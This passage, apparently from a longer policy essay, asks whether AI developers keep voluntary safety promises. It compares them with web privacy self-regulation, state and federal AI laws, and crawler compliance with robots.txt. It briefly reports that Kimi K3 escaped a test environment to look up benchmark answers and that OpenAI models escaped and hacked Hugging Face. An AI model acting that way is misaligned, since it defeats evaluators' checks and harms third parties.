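Do Not Track had no agreed meaning and no regulator behind it. The federal AI framework has a powerful government behind it but still lacks a public definition. On the assumptions used for the fines, withdrawing a new model for 19 days, from June 12 to July 1, would cost a company $95 million, or 95 times California's maximum fine. A company facing that threat has a strong reason to do what officials want, but no particular reason to keep its published promises, because officials may want something else.

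### Attempts to override the states

The federal government could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the order also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws that conflicted with the administration's lighter approach, and singled out laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

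An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to block it. The free speech argument could threaten requirements to publish transparency reports, since they compel companies to make statements. It seems weaker against a rule that makes companies follow safeguards they have already chosen to announce. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so a new act of Congress could displace much of it without a long constitutional fight.

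Anthropic has circulated a bill that would override some state laws. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

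As a national law, the bill could cover developers everywhere and spare them from reconciling California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72 hours. But a company that helps write the law has an interest in keeping it mild. Glachant's model of pollution agreements assumed that companies would lobby to weaken any law that replaced their promises, and Congress may give AI companies a chance to do the same.

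### Could the laws make promises worse?

One objection to these laws is that they may freeze weak rules in place. New York's rewrite is decent evidence for this, since it cut the state's fine for a first violation by 90% to match California's $1 million maximum. A federal law built on the same model could then stop any state from passing stricter rules. SB 53 already prevents California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

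The threshold of 10^26 operations could also become outdated quickly. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

Weak laws can be strengthened later, as California has done with its privacy opt-out since 2020. States can also go further than the laws they copy. New York's AI law follows California's but sets a shorter reporting deadline and lets the state write new rules. Whether the rules get stricter probably depends on whether Congress leaves states free to tighten them.

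Another objection is that companies will promise less once a broken promise can lead to a fine. SB 53 gives them the same reason to be vague as deception law does. Other companies may also learn to be vague from OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project, which could make its accusation only because OpenAI had listed particular safeguards.

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models. The timing fits the objection, but Anthropic gave a different reason: pausing alone would be futile. It also kept several precise promises about procedure, which an overly cautious lawyer would presumably have removed.

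The small fines are another reason to doubt that SB 53 explains the change. If $1 million is too little to make a company keep an expensive promise, it's probably also too little to stop the company from making one. Bad publicity from a lawsuit might matter more. It would be easier to believe that the law deters companies from making promises if companies with similar models wrote vaguer frameworks where the law bound them than where it didn't.

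The problem should also be smaller in the EU. In California, a company that removes a promise from its framework may also remove its legal duty to keep that promise. Under the AI Act, the company still has to reduce the risk and persuade the AI Office that the rest of its framework is enough.

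## Where does the comparison between websites and AI companies break down?

AI developers differ from websites in ways that could make the privacy record a poor guide to whether they will keep their promises. There are far fewer of them, an accident could hurt the developers themselves, and their staff, customers and governments may care more about safety than people cared about cookies. These differences give some grounds for optimism, mostly about promises that are easy to keep or that protect the company itself, and much less about the promise to hold back a dangerous model.

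### A handful of developers

Frontier AI developers are easier to monitor than websites because there are far fewer of them. With only seven opt-out cases in California in 2026, an ordinary website faced almost no risk of enforcement, but seven investigations of frontier developers would cover most of the leading ones. A watchdog group can also read all of the dozen or so frontier safety frameworks, while nobody could read 33,139 compact policies.

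However, the group of companies that matter may not stay small. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. If a developer held back a dangerous ability for six months, anyone might be able to download a model with a similar one by the end of that time.

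There are far fewer AI companies than websites, which should help most when the main difficulty is detecting a breach, as with a promise to publish test results. It helps less with a promise to pause, because a company that pauses can fall behind a single careless rival.

### Harm to the company itself

A website that ignored Do Not Track put only its visitors' privacy at risk. An AI developer could be among the victims of its own accident, which adds a term to the compliance condition:

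C < pF + R + V + D

D is the expected damage to itself that a company avoids by keeping its promise. It is probably larger for AI developers than it was for websites, but it leaves out damage to everyone else. Suppose an accident would cost the world $100 billion, including $10 billion for the developer, and a safeguard lowers the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $100 million to the world but only $10 million to the developer. If it costs $50 million, the developer does better without it. The gap grows with the size of the disaster, because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

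Hugging Face was the direct victim of OpenAI's escaped models, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI has since suffered for the hack too, but at least part of that harm came from California suing and the EU asking questions, and that part belongs in pF.

A founder who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, herself included, should assign a high value to D. But if she also thinks a rival would build the same system a few months later, pausing unilaterally does little to protect her.

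### Employees, investors and customers

Visitors to most websites paid nothing, and the advertisers who did pay wanted the tracking. AI companies depend on customers and researchers who can leave. The customers are the people and businesses that use the models, and the researchers are hard to replace and sometimes care a great deal about safety.

AI companies also face pressure from investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models aren't unacceptably dangerous. A company preparing to sell shares wants to avoid a scandal. Securities law also penalizes misleading statements to investors, so a safety promise becomes riskier to break once the company repeats it in a prospectus.

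When OpenAI announced the release of Astra in September, it planned to offer the model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. This let OpenAI satisfy everyone while giving up fairly little, because most customers would get the product and few of them needed the restricted abilities.

But customers mainly want safety for themselves. A bank will reject an AI agent that leaks its records, but it has little reason to pay extra to reduce the chance that a stranger uses the same model to make a weapon. Investors and employees who own shares lose money when a release is delayed. The reward R is therefore probably substantial for reliability and data security but small for preventing catastrophes that would mostly hurt other people.

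### Dangers that may never arrive

A P3P policy described what a company was already doing with data, whereas much of a frontier safety framework describes what a company would do about a danger that hasn't appeared yet. Signing the framework therefore costs little at the time. If a developer sees a 5% chance that it will have to pause, at a cost of $2 billion, the promise has an expected cost of $100 million when it signs. If a model then crosses the threshold that requires a pause, keeping the promise costs the full $2 billion, so the decision to sign is weak evidence that the developer would pause.

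Do Not Track failed in much the same way, since advertisers were more willing to cooperate when they expected few people to use it. But AI companies' safety promises are harder to check than websites' privacy promises. If a company skips a test and nothing bad happens, people may never learn whether the test mattered.

Uncertainty can also make a company more likely to keep a promise, because the company may take a danger more seriously once its own models display it, as OpenAI seems to have done when it slowed Astra's development. But uncertainty also gives companies a legitimate reason to revise their promises, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is based on new evidence or on cost. On balance, this difference makes the prediction more pessimistic.

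### Governments with a security interest

Web privacy mainly concerned consumer protection agencies, but intelligence agencies take an interest in AI. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

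An AI company can't ignore government pressure as easily as advertisers ignored the FTC's encouragement. But security agencies also want powerful models for their own use, perhaps sooner than a company's safety staff would like. When a model is delayed, outsiders can't tell whether the company was following its published framework or a private government request, which makes it hard to learn from the results. Government interest should produce more restraint on hacking and weapons, though not necessarily the restraint that companies promised.

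For example, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic recently tested unreleased models and separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

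No specific law appears to have required this, and the companies gave up the credit for publishing remarkable results. But the administration had asked the labs to pause this line of work, and VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement doesn't announce a pause, and it argues that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

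The companies also had a selfish reason to keep the details quiet, because they use vulnerable encryption themselves. They are hurrying to move their own systems to newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Their restraint is welcome, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if D were small and the NSA were not watching.

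### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, is a somewhat better example. Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The company said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with weights that anyone could download (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

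Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts to its model's hacking skills by comparing the released model with a version trained without them. On its test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks and the other version solved 90.5%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so the cuts put Moonshot's model behind a rival it would otherwise have beaten on this test.

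The commercial cost was probably small, because K3.1 Pro still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of AI coding agents, and coding is what most customers would pay for. K3.1 Pro also scored far higher on hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33.3%, so Moonshot slowed the growth of a dangerous ability but did not prevent it.

Moonshot also had reasons to look responsible. Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August by escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips. About a week before the release, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. Those rules were only a draft, but V, the value of averting or softening a law, was clearly not zero.

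Moonshot had not signed the Seoul commitments, so its decision suggests that a company may show restraint without having promised to. If so, when companies that did promise show restraint, the promise isn't necessarily the cause. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a clearer example of a company showing restraint against its own interests than Moonshot's decision or the cryptography findings, because the government was pressing it to accept them.

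### Were P3P and Do Not Track hand-picked failures?

If most other privacy programs had succeeded, P3P and Do Not Track would be a misleading pair to reason from.

*Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a history published by the advocacy group World Privacy Forum, reviews eight leading American privacy efforts from about 1997 to 2007.

| Program | Began | Situation by 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group, for companies selling information that identifies or locates people | 1997 | Closed in 2001 |
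| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | No reported substantive activity since 2001 |
| BBBOnLine's privacy program | 1998 | Stopped taking applications in 2007, then disappeared |
| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | Down to two members by 2003, revived around 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | Closed after about two years |
| US–EU Safe Harbor, for companies moving data out of Europe | 2000 | Still running, with spotty compliance |
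| Self-regulatory option in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | 1998 | Still running, with few participants |
| P3P | 1997 | Still in some use, with widespread errors |

Industry ran the first five programs alone. Three closed, one went dormant, and the fifth, the Network Advertising Initiative, recovered only when the FTC took an interest again. P3P and Do Not Track look fairly typical compared with these programs.

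Both programs with a formal government role survived, but that didn't guarantee that companies complied. Three studies of Safe Harbor found that many, and perhaps most, of the companies claiming to belong did not meet its requirements. The Commerce Department, which ran the program, hardly ever enforced it.

Gellman and Dixon count a program's disappearance as a failure, which could be unfair to one that closed because a law had made it unnecessary. The Individual Reference Services Group gave that reason when it shut down, but the law it cited did not cover its members. Gellman and Dixon are also critics of self-regulation, and they acknowledge that their history isn't comprehensive, but they chose programs for their prominence, not for how the programs ended.

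The larger limitation is that these eight programs faced the same regulators in the same decade, and political interest in privacy faded for all of them at about the same time, so they provide much less evidence than eight independent tests would. They are good evidence of how American privacy programs fare when the federal government loses interest, but they reveal little about voluntary standards elsewhere.

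The history also weakens the common explanation that voluntary commitments fail because outsiders have little part in writing them. Consumer advocates and academics helped write both P3P and Do Not Track, and both standards failed. Griffin objected in 2023 that academics and civil society had hardly any part in the White House commitments. Including them may well produce better rules, but it doesn't give a company a reason to follow those rules.

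### Two standards that held

No general law made websites encrypt their connections, but most now do. The share of pages that Firefox loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 58% in mid-2017 to 81% in early 2020. Sites need a digital certificate to prove their identity to browsers, and one reason for the rise was that a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt began giving certificates away in late 2015.

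The other reason was pressure from browser makers. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began marking unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. In July 2018 it extended the warning to every unencrypted page. These warnings made shops that didn't encrypt their sites look unsafe to customers.

Internet Explorer and Chrome had similar power over websites, but Internet Explorer relied on what companies wrote about themselves, while Chrome could check an encrypted connection directly in a fraction of a second.

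Card payments are a closer parallel to AI safety, because nobody can verify a shop's security that quickly. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies created a common security standard in 2004. A shop accepts it in its contract with the bank that processes its payments. If the shop breaks the rules, the card company can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the shop. At worst, the shop can no longer take cards. The largest shops must bring in a qualified assessor every year, while small ones usually fill in a questionnaire. Card companies and banks have good reason to insist on this, because fraud costs them money.

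Verizon, whose staff assess companies against the standard, found in a 2019 review that only about 28% of organizations were fully compliant between their yearly assessments. Even so, the standard has lasted for more than 20 years, and merchants keep paying for assessments because they would otherwise lose their card sales.

In both cases the pressure came from private companies that could penalize offenders and wanted to. Cloud providers, insurers and large customers might do the same for AI. They couldn't verify that a model was safe as easily as Chrome verifies a certificate, but they could require a report from a qualified assessor, as card companies do. One obstacle is that the largest cloud providers, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, also build AI models or invest heavily in the companies that do, whereas card companies don't usually compete with the shops they police.

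### A request that AI companies receive every day

AI companies already face a machine-readable request of their own. A web crawler is a program that fetches pages automatically, and since 1994 site owners have used a small text file called robots.txt to list what crawlers should leave alone. A simple one looks like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/public/
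```

The first group is a request that GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, stay off the whole site. The asterisk in the second group covers every crawler the file doesn't name. Those crawlers may fetch anything outside the drafts folder. They may also fetch the public folder inside it, because the longer, more specific path takes priority. GPTBot has its own group, so the second one doesn't apply to it.

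A robots.txt file doesn't block anything. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) notes that the system relies on good faith. As with P3P, companies also benefit when a site states no preference. Under the standard, a crawler that is denied access to a site's robots.txt file may treat the denial as permission to fetch everything. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) had to correct its November figures, which counted 715 sites that denied access to the file as blocking every crawler. The correction cut the share of leading sites that disallow GPTBot from 25.2% to 16.8%.

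Site owners have started using the file to restrict AI crawlers, a purpose its inventors didn't foresee. According to *terms.txt* (2026), these restrictions barely existed in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the text in the training collections that researchers examined, and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

### How often do AI crawlers obey?

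Estimates of how often crawlers obey robots.txt depend heavily on who does the measuring and which crawlers they include. In the most careful test, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues varied the robots.txt rules on their university's sites and watched 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. Bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

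TollBit, which monitors bots and helps publishers charge for their content, found that 30% of all AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 went against explicit robots.txt instructions, according to Digiday. For the first half of 2026, it looked at page fetchers, which load a page when somebody asks a chatbot a question. About 15% of those it identified on European sites reached disallowed pages, according to PPC Land. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that compliance improved.

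*The Agentic Web Index*, from Known Agents, a company that sells robots.txt tools, reports much higher compliance, with bots following the rules 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 websites. That figure covers all bots, and AI-related ones make up 28% of the traffic. If the figure counts visits, AI bots would have complied about 95% of the time even if they committed every violation. But the count may include visits to pages that no rule forbids, which would overstate compliance.

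Both companies have something to sell, and each drew its sample from its own customers or users. TollBit's sample covers 3,906 publishers, only 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. Some violations may also come from impostors, since a scraper can use another company's name. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier research that found moderate compliance and attributed some of the violations to such spoofing.

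The clearest pattern is that crawlers collecting training data follow robots.txt more closely than page fetchers do. Earlier research found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, followed robots.txt as written. TollBit found that OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt.

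OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page, so it doesn't regard fetching a disallowed page as a broken promise. In December 2025, it removed wording about the fetcher's compliance from its documentation. Perplexity takes the same position on user requests, and Google states in its documentation that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it.

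OpenAI's argument has some force, since nobody expects an ordinary browser to obey robots.txt, but it is also convenient for the company. A developer loses very little by leaving one newspaper out of a huge training collection, while a chatbot that can't open the page its user wants gives a visibly worse answer. European rules add to the difference. Copyright law lets owners refuse data mining through a machine-readable notice, and the EU's Code of Practice commits companies that sign it to follow robots.txt when they gather training data.

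Companies' promises to obey sites' refusals don't depend only on how much they would lose by obeying, though. Similar shares of sites refuse Anthropic and Perplexity. In North America, 26% of sites disallow each company's fetcher, and in Europe 9% disallow Anthropic's and 13% disallow Perplexity's. The two companies also compete for some of the same users, but only Anthropic says it will obey the refusals.

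### Agreeing on better terms

The robots.txt format lets a website owner say which crawlers may fetch a page, but not what a company may do with the page afterward. In early 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group to fill that gap. One of its two documents defines a vocabulary for preferences about AI, and the other explains how to attach those preferences to web pages. The group meant to finish both by August 2025, but had finished neither by the end of that year.

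Before the group existed, Gahnberg wrote that such a signal would start from a stronger position than Do Not Track, because copyright already gives owners rights to assert. He also warned that courts were still deciding how far those rights apply to AI training. The vocabulary also has to express more than Do Not Track's single bit, since an owner might accept search but refuse training.

In July 2026, Cloudflare, whose network serves more than 20% of web domains, added a field to its own set of signals that lets a site owner ask a bot to store nothing, to quote briefly and link back, or to use the page in full. Since September 15, it has also blocked training crawlers and page fetchers by default from pages with advertisements on newly added sites. Companies whose crawlers identify themselves can therefore no longer simply ignore the owner's wishes, though a crawler disguised as a person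 may still get through.

Regulators have also started to act. In June, the UK's competition authority moved to require Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features, but The Media Leader reports that Google still has months to comply.

Not all website owners want to block AI crawlers. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked them lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. OpenAI also leaves sites out of ChatGPT's search answers if they block its search crawler, which may be why only 6.7% of leading sites in AnswerIndex's survey block it.

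### Why a copied page is not a skipped test

A site owner can find a crawler that broke her rule by checking her own server's records, without asking the AI company. She knows what the rule requires because she wrote it, and she can refuse to serve the page to the crawler. With a safety test, the company usually writes the rule and keeps the records, and members of the public can't protect themselves from a dangerous model by blocking it.

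The robots.txt request is therefore the easier one to enforce, yet AI companies have only partly honored it, and they have honored it least where doing so would make their products worse. That is a reason to worry about promises that outsiders can't check. But the people running these companies may care far more about preventing a catastrophe than about a newspaper's wishes, so how they run their crawlers is an imperfect guide to how they handle dangerous models.
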